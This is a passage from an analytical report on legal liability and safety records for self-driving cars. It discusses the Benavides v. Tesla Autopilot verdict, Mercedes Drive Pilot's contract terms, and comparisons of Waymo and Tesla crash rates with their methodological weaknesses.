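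Tesla's purchase agreement affects the owner more than the pedestrian. It requires the owner to take disputes to binding arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a jury, and to give up the right to join a class action. An owner who believes the software caused the crash must therefore pursue Tesla alone. Buyers who did reach court as a group have had other problems. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's claims that its cars could fully drive themselves, because the buyers could not prove they had all seen the same statement.

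Tesla's advertising may undermine its contracts. In July 2026, Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old who uses its self-driving software to visit her family and run errands. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts the video with Tesla's warning that none of the software's features can replace an attentive person at the wheel. Brian White, a lawyer who handles car crashes, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would gain most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. He also thinks such marketing could make Tesla liable if it leads them to trust the software too much. A jury had already considered a similar argument about Autopilot.

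### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The collision killed her and severely injured him. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. Their case against Tesla went to trial in Miami in 2025.

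Their lawyers argued that Autopilot's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads for which it was not designed, it checked their attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera, and its emergency braking did not respond to hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. McGee had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead, and he told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

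Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argued that any safety feature may encourage a few drivers to be reckless while protecting many others, so a carmaker that has to pay for the reckless few may leave the feature out. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business and insurance groups add the example of a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane. It would sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind might run into it.

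That is a reasonable objection to the braking claim. It is weaker against the other two claims, because neither limiting where Autopilot works nor pointing a camera at the driver would make a car stop suddenly. Tesla has since added the camera. But Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it, so later improvements do not prove that the 2019 car was defective.

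The jury gave McGee 67% of the blame and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages, the money meant to make up for the harm, at $129 million, $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case* breaks this down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's share was about $86.4 million, but he was no longer a defendant. Tesla owed none of that share, regardless of what he or his insurer had paid in the earlier settlement.

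The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla has to pay all of this because Florida did not divide punitive damages according to blame. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Before the trial, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions several things that may have led the jury to punish Tesla: its history of crashes, its exaggerated descriptions of Autopilot and suggestions at trial that it had deleted data about this crash. Tesla said it had failed to hand over the data by mistake, and its motion notes that the court had rejected an accusation of bad faith. In October 2025, however, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court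 to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain data did not exist, but an independent researcher had recovered it.

The dispute over data also shows how hard it can be to hold a seller responsible. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said no one would have noticed the missing records without their forensic specialist. Most victims could not afford a specialist unless their lawyers expected a very large award.

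In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Tesla's motion had also argued that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its share of the compensatory damages. The possible results differ a great deal:

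| Result of the appeal | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total | Share of the $129m harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m | 188% |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensatory | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m | 132% |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as compensatory | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m | 33% |
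| Tesla wins outright | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

Without punitive damages, Tesla would have paid $17.4 million less than the settlement it turned down. The percentages depend on the jury's estimate of the harm, which Tesla disputes. Tesla argued that the evidence supported no more than $69 million. If the harm was $69 million, $42.6 million would cover about 62% of it.

### Why one large verdict may not be enough

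If the verdict stands, Tesla will pay almost twice the amount at which the jury valued the harm. Even a payment that large may still give a company too little reason to invest in safety, because in deciding how much to spend on a precaution, it has to consider all the crashes it might prevent, including those that would cost it nothing.

Suppose that all crashes are equally harmful, that some end in a verdict like this one, and that Tesla pays nothing for the others. For Tesla to bear the full cost of harm on average, 53% of crashes would have to end in such a verdict. If only one in twenty did, Tesla would pay for about 9% of the harm, well below the 33% the jury assigned to it. If Tesla also settled each of the other nineteen for a tenth of the harm, its share would rise to about 19%.

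The real figures are unknown because most similar cases against Tesla have been dismissed or settled privately. In one case, Genesis Mendoza Martinez's 2014 Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway in February 2023. The truck had its lights flashing and was blocking the road to protect another crash scene. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. The collision killed Mendoza Martinez and seriously injured his brother in the passenger seat. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reports that Tesla settled with the family on undisclosed terms, less than two months before a trial due to start on October 26, 2026.

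A large verdict probably makes settlements like this more expensive, since both sides now know what a jury might do, so *Benavides* could have a much greater effect than the number of similar verdicts suggests. But that effect could disappear if the appeals court removes the punitive damages or a state changes its law. A Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and restricted when juries could award punitive damages against them. It died in committee in March 2026, but senators can introduce it again.

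Punitive damages may also encourage the wrong improvements. If juries punish Tesla mainly for overselling Autopilot and withholding data, it can protect itself by advertising more carefully and handing over its records. More honest advertising might well prevent some crashes, because drivers who expect less of the software will watch the road more closely. But damages awarded for those reasons would give Tesla little reason to spend money on better braking.

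### Injured drivers

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers. This greatly affects what Tesla owes. Suppose a driver suffers $3 million of harm and a jury finds him two-thirds to blame and Tesla one-third. Under the simplest version of comparative fault, he receives $1 million. But most states bar people from recovering anything once their share of the blame passes a threshold, usually half. In those states he receives nothing, according to Marquette Law School. Florida adopted such a bar in 2023, too late to affect *Benavides*.

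A passenger in the same car would usually be blameless and could still recover Tesla's one-third share of the damages. Tesla might therefore owe a passenger $1 million and the driver nothing for the same injury. A robotaxi company has no such advantage. Customer demand for safety may not make up for the driver's weaker claim, because overconfident drivers are the least willing to pay for a safer car.

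Injured drivers can also sue for misrepresentation. In the fire truck case, Judge Vince Chhabria let the family argue that Tesla had misled buyers about what Autopilot could do, and he called the name itself "plausibly misleading". The case settled, so no jury will decide how much blame that argument would have shifted from the driver to Tesla.

### Mercedes Drive Pilot and the moral crumple zone

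Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot falls between a Waymo and a supervised Tesla. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver can stop watching the road under certain conditions but has to take over when the car signals. In March 2022, Mercedes executives told *Road & Track* that the company would accept legal responsibility for what the car did with Drive Pilot engaged. The magazine concluded that drivers would no longer be liable then, and other publications repeated the story. If that is right, a pedestrian hit by a Mercedes would be in much the same position as one hit by a Waymo.

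Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of autonomous vehicles, argued in September 2023 that the press had misunderstood what Mercedes had agreed to. In his view, Mercedes had agreed only to accept liability for product defects, which the law already required. It had not agreed to take the driver's place when someone sues over careless driving. The pedestrian would still have to go through the expense of proving a defect to get money from Mercedes.

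Mercedes's contract supports Koopman. Changing Lanes used to cite Mercedes as a good example, but reversed that view after examining the American subscription terms, last updated in March 2024. Under these terms, the driver is a "fallback-ready user" who remains responsible for his actions at all times. Mercedes limits its liability to him in claims of negligence, product liability and strict liability. He must go to arbitration and may not join a class action. His own insurance pays first, and he waives subrogation, an insurer's right to recover money from whoever caused the loss.

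The waiver could affect who pays even when the injured person is a pedestrian. Suppose the driver's insurer pays her $250,000 and then discovers that a software fault caused the crash. The insurer would normally try to recover the money from Mercedes. If a court upholds the waiver, the insurer cannot do so, and the cost stays with the insurer and the customers who pay its premiums. The pedestrian is no worse off, and she could still sue Mercedes for the rest of her losses because she did not sign anything. But Mercedes avoids paying the $250,000, so it has less financial reason to fix the fault.

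With Level 3, unlike with a Waymo, a crash can also happen while the car is handing control to the driver. Suppose a driver is reading his email when Drive Pilot asks him to take over, and the car hits the pedestrian three seconds later. The driver can argue that the request came too late, and Mercedes can argue that he responded too slowly. Greenberg Traurig observes that both may be liable in such cases, and that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of the risk.

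Koopman calls Mercedes' approach a "moral crumple zone" strategy, a term from a 2016 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the company that built it. Cummings made a similar point about Tesla in a podcast interview after the *Benavides* verdict. She said the driver had been "the scapegoat", but that once Tesla's cars really drive themselves, there will be nobody but Tesla to blame.

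The idea fits the man reading his email, because Mercedes had told him he could. It only partly fits McGee, who believed that Autopilot would brake for him but was also speeding and looking for his phone. It hardly fits a driver in Texas whose Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports federal investigators' finding that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

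Under Logue's version of enterprise liability, Tesla would pay for the economic losses in all of these crashes, including the one in Texas. Tesla objects that carmakers "do not insure the world" against reckless drivers. A robotaxi company rarely has to make that argument about its own cars, because they have no driver who might press the accelerator.

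## Do fleet-operated cars have better safety records?

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes detailed figures on how far its cars travel without a human driver. Calculating a crash rate requires knowing the distance driven, so most of the evidence about fleet-operated cars comes from Waymo.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

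| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers. These figures were still the newest in late November 2026. In the previous update, Waymo (2026) reported almost the same reductions over 220 million miles.

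Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, and includes injuries to people inside or outside the car. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and trips with a safety driver. The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts its cars use most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

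It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but dividing crashes by total miles would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. This adjustment increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, although some of those probably go unreported too.

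The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with about 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other people cause most of them. This pattern motivates Wansley's proposal for contact responsibility.

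Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Their largest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types, and found the greatest reduction at intersections. The research is still not independent, and Quartz reports that critics want more evaluations by people outside the company.

### Checks by other researchers

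The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 977 incidents that robotaxi companies had reported to the government between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a human was driving, which left 736. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

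Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as the company's own figure.

But the two sources give different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The next table shows injury crashes per million miles. The third column of figures shows the human rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated, increased by Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes.

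| City | Waymo's cars | Humans, Waymo's estimate | Humans, Teoh and colleagues, adjusted | Reduction on each estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 71% and 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 65% and 66% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 84% and 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 | 90% and 64% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is nearly identical to that of Teoh and colleagues in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. One reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo matched its estimate to the denser streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach probably better reflects the risk a human driver would face on those streets. But much of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, which accounts for almost a third of its miles, depends on that adjustment. On either estimate,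 Waymo's cars have a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in all four cities.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Robotaxis are newer than most cars, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Claims are also closer than police reports to what an operator pays for. However, they omit victims who never seek compensation, and Waymo helped conduct this study of its own cars.

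A smaller comparison was less favorable. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco, using data from state and federal regulators. Waymo had 14 crashes in about a million miles, a rate of 14.1 per million miles, compared with 15.5 for Uber drivers. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times that of the Uber drivers. Waymo had to report every scrape and Uber drivers may not have, but Waymo's cars did more of their driving at night, when there was less traffic. None of Waymo's crashes injured anyone, whereas 24% of the Uber crashes involved a claim of injury.

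Chen and Shladover also looked at Cruise, which ran its own driverless taxis in the same city. Cruise had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, roughly four times Waymo's rate. Both companies had to report minor crashes, so differences in reporting are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A company can evidently run its own fleet and still have a poor safety record.

Robotaxis often travel empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well they drive. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect by comparing crashes from all driverless fleets with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Among crashes serious enough to injure someone, deploy an airbag or require a tow, 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. When the robotaxi had someone inside,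 the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash hurts someone. They do not explain why there are fewer crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

In early 2026, Tesla reported one major collision for every 5.3 million miles that its North American customers drove with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to Teslarati (2026). Teslas that people drove themselves, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, had one every 2.2 million miles. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) gives Tesla's estimate for all American drivers as one every 660,000 miles. On these figures, Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have about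 an eighth of the national rate of major collisions.

The national comparison is the weaker of the two. In a letter to the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal summarized criticisms from a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object that Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys, but counts national crashes when a vehicle has to be towed. Many towed cars have been in milder crashes, so the national rate looks worse. Tesla replies that the federal sample of tow-away crashes is the closest match in severity to its own measure, and acknowledges that its assumptions could push the national average up or down. The senators point out that Tesla could have used the government's published figures for airbag crashes. They add that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many of its safety features.

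Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, avoids both problems by comparing Teslas with other Teslas, and it separates the results by road type. Compared with manually driven Teslas with the same safety features, cars using Full Self-Driving had 69% fewer major collisions on busy through roads, 50% fewer on urban collector streets and 40% fewer on small local streets.

Comparing highways and other roads separately is important because drivers use Full Self-Driving more on highways, where crashes are rarer. In 2025, highways made up 63% of the miles driven with Full Self-Driving and 46% of the miles driven manually. If cars had 0.2 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.8 on other roads, with or without the software, the overall rate would be 0.42 for Full Self-Driving and 0.52 for manual driving. The software would appear to prevent almost a fifth of collisions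 even though it had no effect.

Even on the same type of road, drivers can choose when to use the software. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, those harder miles count as manual driving. Tesla says that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results do not prove cause and effect.

Another problem is how Tesla decides which crashes involve the software. It counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the software steers into a bad position and the driver takes control ten seconds before the collision, Tesla's method adds the crash to the manual total. This makes Full Self-Driving look better and manual driving look worse. But drivers surely cause some of the crashes that happen 5 to 30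 seconds after the system turns off. Only Tesla has the data to determine how many crashes the five-second cutoff affects.

Tesla has since made a similar claim for Europe. It reports that cars using the software in five countries had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manually driven ones over 65 million kilometers (Thai, 2026). Tesla calculated the figure using its own method, so it does not settle the doubts about the American data.

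Independent research on driver assistance is less encouraging. In 2024, IIHS and a sister organization that analyzes insurance losses studied Nissan and BMW systems that steer and control speed. They found little evidence that these systems prevented crashes beyond those that simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising such a system is monotonous, which wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The systems studied in 2024 did much less than Tesla's Full Self-Driving does now, so the results may not apply to it.

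### Federal crash reports and investigations

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which their automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Robotaxi companies originally had to report almost any contact, even if the damage was trivial, while makers of driver-assistance systems have to report only more serious crashes. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for minor crashes, bringing it closer to the threshold for human drivers' reports to the police.

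The order was meant to help NHTSA find defects, and its crash counts are a poor way to compare companies' safety. It does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travel. A company with 100 reported crashes could be much safer than one with ten if its cars drove 50 times as far. Until 2025, a robotaxi that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot could also add to the total. The raw count is therefore likely to make a robotaxi company look worse than a company that sells driver assistance.

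Counting tow-away crashes would probably exaggerate how serious robotaxi crashes are. Jang found 791 reports in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Yet somebody else had usually hit the automated car, often while it was standing still. Operators probably tow any robotaxi that cannot continue driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

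Researchers can correct for some of this by reading the written description of each crash, as the IIHS team did. They cannot do this for Tesla because, according to the Office of Senator Markey, it is the only company that regularly withholds the details of crashes involving its software as confidential business information. Robotaxi companies also withhold some details. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read, but only two were too incomplete to judge.

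NHTSA can demand more information than it publishes, and it has opened several investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In October 2024, it began examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later, it opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars over reports that the software had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. The agency was then reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to a Xinhua article in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). This later investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if the agency finds an unreasonable risk.

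NHTSA also sends investigators to individual crashes. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that the agency opened nearly 50 of these special investigations into Teslas with driver assistance between 2016 and June 2026. The most recent concerned the fatal crash into a home in Texas.

These cases identify specific dangers, but they cannot show whether Tesla's system is more dangerous than Waymo's, because NHTSA often acts on complaints and Tesla has millions of customers who can complain. Fleet operators have also attracted official attention, Waymo for its cars' behavior around school buses and construction zones and Tesla for its robotaxis. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed near schools.

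### Comparing Waymo with Tesla

Whether Tesla or Waymo seems safer depends on which airbag deployments are counted. Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles, or 0.19 per million, based on airbags in its own cars. Waymo's rate for airbags in its own cars is 0.05 per million miles, which makes Waymo seem about four times as safe. Tesla seems about a third safer if its figure is instead compared with Waymo's rate of 0.29 per million miles, which includes crashes where an airbag deploys in any vehicle.

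The second comparison is better, but the cars still drive on different roads. Most miles with Full Self-Driving are on highways, while Waymo's published rates exclude freeways. Cars usually crash less often per mile on highways, so this difference probably favors Tesla. But city traffic is also slower, and a slow collision is less likely to set off an airbag, which favors Waymo. Tesla would have to publish its rates for the streets where Waymo operates to show which effect is larger.

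A more basic problem with comparing crash rates is that human supervisors catch some of the software's mistakes. Suppose one company's software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 98% of them, so the car crashes once every 5 million miles. A second company's software makes such a mistake once every 5 million miles, with no driver to catch it. The two cars have the same crash rate, although the first company's software makes dangerous mistakes 50 times as often. Tesla cites the driver's ability to take over as one reason for its low collision rate.

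The combined record of driver and software matters to a pedestrian, but it is a poor guide to whether operators invest more in safety than sellers do, because Tesla's record partly reflects its customers' unpaid work supervising the software. Supervision could also make the software look worse than it is, since a driver may cause a crash by grabbing the wheel unnecessarily or pressing the accelerator by mistake.

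Finally, outsiders can check much of Waymo's work but little of Tesla's. Waymo provides the federal report number of every crash it counts, along with its mileage in each area, so others can repeat the calculation. Tesla publishes totals from data its cars send back. It says that poor reception or damage to a car's communication equipment can prevent the company from recording a crash.

Some conclusions hold despite these problems. Waymo's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on city streets, probably at least 60% fewer. Waymo's advantage in airbag crashes would disappear only if its estimate of the human rate were more than five times too high. Tesla's comparison with its own cars makes it plausible that people crash less with Full Self-Driving than without it, but the benefit could be much smaller than Tesla reports. Nobody yet knows how much safer a Waymo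 is than a supervised Tesla on the same street.

Waymo's record also does not represent all fleet-operated cars. Cruise did much worse. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed about once every 57,000 miles by mid-January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but many of those crashes may have been minor, so that figure is not comparable to the rates for major collisions either.

### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large robotaxi fleet has few to study. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars through 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have about one in the 50 million miles the study covered. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

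Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically reliable result. However, its total of about three crashes with serious injuries or worse includes any deaths, so at most three were fatal. If Waymo's cars were no safer than average drivers, they would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so the record is encouraging but well short of proof. If the cars prevent half of fatal crashes, Waymo will probably need about 750 million miles to demonstrate it.

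Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that it would prevent many of the deaths that people cause, but they don't show how many deaths it might cause in ways that people would not. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) quotes Wansley's warning that autonomous vehicles "will make errors that human drivers would not make."

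Tesla's customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by early 2026, more than enough to compare the death rate of supervised driving with the national rate. At the national rate of about 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance would lead to around 110 deaths. But outside researchers lack a reliable count of the deaths that occurred. The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and the Office of Senator Markey says this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla must still report a fatal crash to NHTSA once it learns of it, but if it withholds the crash description from the public, nobody outside the company and the government can tell what the software did.

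## Is operation the cause of the difference?

Waymo pays for its crashes and has few of them, but paying may not be the reason it has few. Its cars also carry more sensors than Teslas do, stay on streets that Waymo has mapped, and are newer than most. Waymo needs permits that ordinary drivers don't, has a rich parent company, and may have had better software than its rivals before it carried any passengers. Any of these could explain its record.

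Some of the other possible causes of the difference could themselves be results of paying for crashes. Suppose a company fits a $5,000 sensor to each car because it expects to save more than that in damages. A researcher who compared only cars with the same sensors would conclude that liability makes no difference, because the comparison leaves out a precaution the company took because it was liable. A company might also choose its service areas and maintenance differently because it pays for crashes. The company's wealth, the rules it faces and the original quality of its software are more clearly separate causes.

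### Sensors, streets and newer cars

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone. On a call with investors in July 2026, Tesla (2026) presented its robotaxis as proof that cameras are enough. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI work, mocked "so-called experts" who had wanted lidar, radar, maps "and the entire kitchen sink". He cited 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car and "zero notable incidents". At the human rate in Waymo's cities, average drivers would have had about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance. It is short enough that they would have had about a one-in-four chance of having none.

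Good sensors do not guarantee a good record either. Cruise's cars had lidar, radar and detailed maps, yet they crashed about four times as often as Waymo's in San Francisco. A New Jersey bill would require driverless cars to have cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* says this would effectively ban Tesla's robotaxis. If the bill passed and Tesla added the sensors, researchers could compare its cars with and without them.

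Limited service areas explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, because Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same districts. They matter more in a comparison with Tesla's customers, who can use their software almost anywhere. They can also improve a company's record without preventing any crashes, because a passenger who can't take a robotaxi through a dangerous junction may take an ordinary taxi through it instead.

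The age of the cars explains little so far, because Waymo's advantage in insurance claims is almost as large when its cars are compared with recent human-driven cars. Tesla's robotaxis are also new, so age cannot explain any difference between the two companies' fleets. Age could matter much more once private owners have ten-year-old driverless cars, if fleets stay as new as Smith and Wansley expect in *Regulating Robotaxis*.

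### Permits and money

Operators may be safer because regulators watch them more closely. Smith and Wansley point out that companies have so far deployed automated vehicles only in fleets, and that a few companies can follow complicated rules more easily than millions of car owners can. Imposing those rules on companies also causes less political trouble. These differences partly explain why California and the federal government demand more crash reports from developers of automated driving than from ordinary drivers, and why some states demand more insurance.

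However, these duties depend on how the law classifies a car, so a company can operate a fleet without taking on all of them. Tesla (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in January that it did not have the permits to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles. All its rides in the state had a safety driver at the wheel and used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the same Level 2 driver assistance it sells to customers. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data the state requires from companies with more automated cars.

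Running a fleet has evidently not made Tesla welcome outside scrutiny. In the same filing, it opposed a blanket rule that companies must publish the conditions in which their cars can drive. It argued that these details could reveal trade secrets and that the state's motor vehicle department already publishes a description for each permit holder. It also said the commission had no authority to add requirements for services that use driver assistance.

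NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit of only about 1,000 vehicles on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi began commercial service in Austin. NHTSA is asking how Tesla certified that a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors met federal safety standards. It would presumably have asked the same question if Tesla had sold the cars to private buyers, so the audit is probably a response to the unusual design and not to Tesla's role as operator.

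Money does not explain the difference between the companies either. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company had $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay for any likely crash. Cruise's parent, General Motors, lost more than $10 billion on Cruise over eight years. A rich parent probably helped Waymo spend years testing before it earned much from fares, but Cruise also had a rich parent, and its cars crashed far more often than Waymo's.

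### Accepting liability as a signal

Selection is harder to rule out. Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, thinks regulators should use it. He argues that a company confident in its software will agree to pay for crashes, while a company with doubts will look for ways to avoid paying. Even outsiders who don't understand the engineering can see whether a company accepts responsibility. Miller would therefore refuse a permit to any company that does not accept full liability for crashes that happen while its system is in control.

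Suppose two companies could each earn $50 million a year from a robotaxi fleet before paying for any harm. The first company's cars would cause $10 million of harm a year and the second's would cause $80 million. If a permit requires the holder to pay for all the harm its cars cause, only the first company applies. The regulator has identified the safer company without inspecting its software, and the roads are safer because the second company's cars are not on them. But the rule has not changed how either company builds its cars, and the first company's cars would cause $10 million of harm a year with or without it.

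Now suppose the second company could spend $25 million a year on better software and cut its harm to $15 million. It would make $10 million after all its costs, so it improves the software and applies for a permit. This time, liability changed a company's behavior. In both cases, though, an outsider sees a company that accepts liability and has fairly safe cars.

To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to compare a company's behavior before and after its liability changed, or across places with different rules. Waymo allows neither comparison, because it accepts liability in every city it serves. Miller notes that Waymo's crash record and prompt reporting match its attitude to liability, as he would expect if acceptance is a good signal. He offers no evidence that accepting liability changed what Waymo did.

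Whether liability makes companies safer or only sorts them matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to make sellers safer by changing the law, though it may not matter to a regulator deciding which companies to allow on the road. If liability only sorts companies, making Tesla pay for its customers' crashes might lead it to raise prices or withdraw the product without changing the software.

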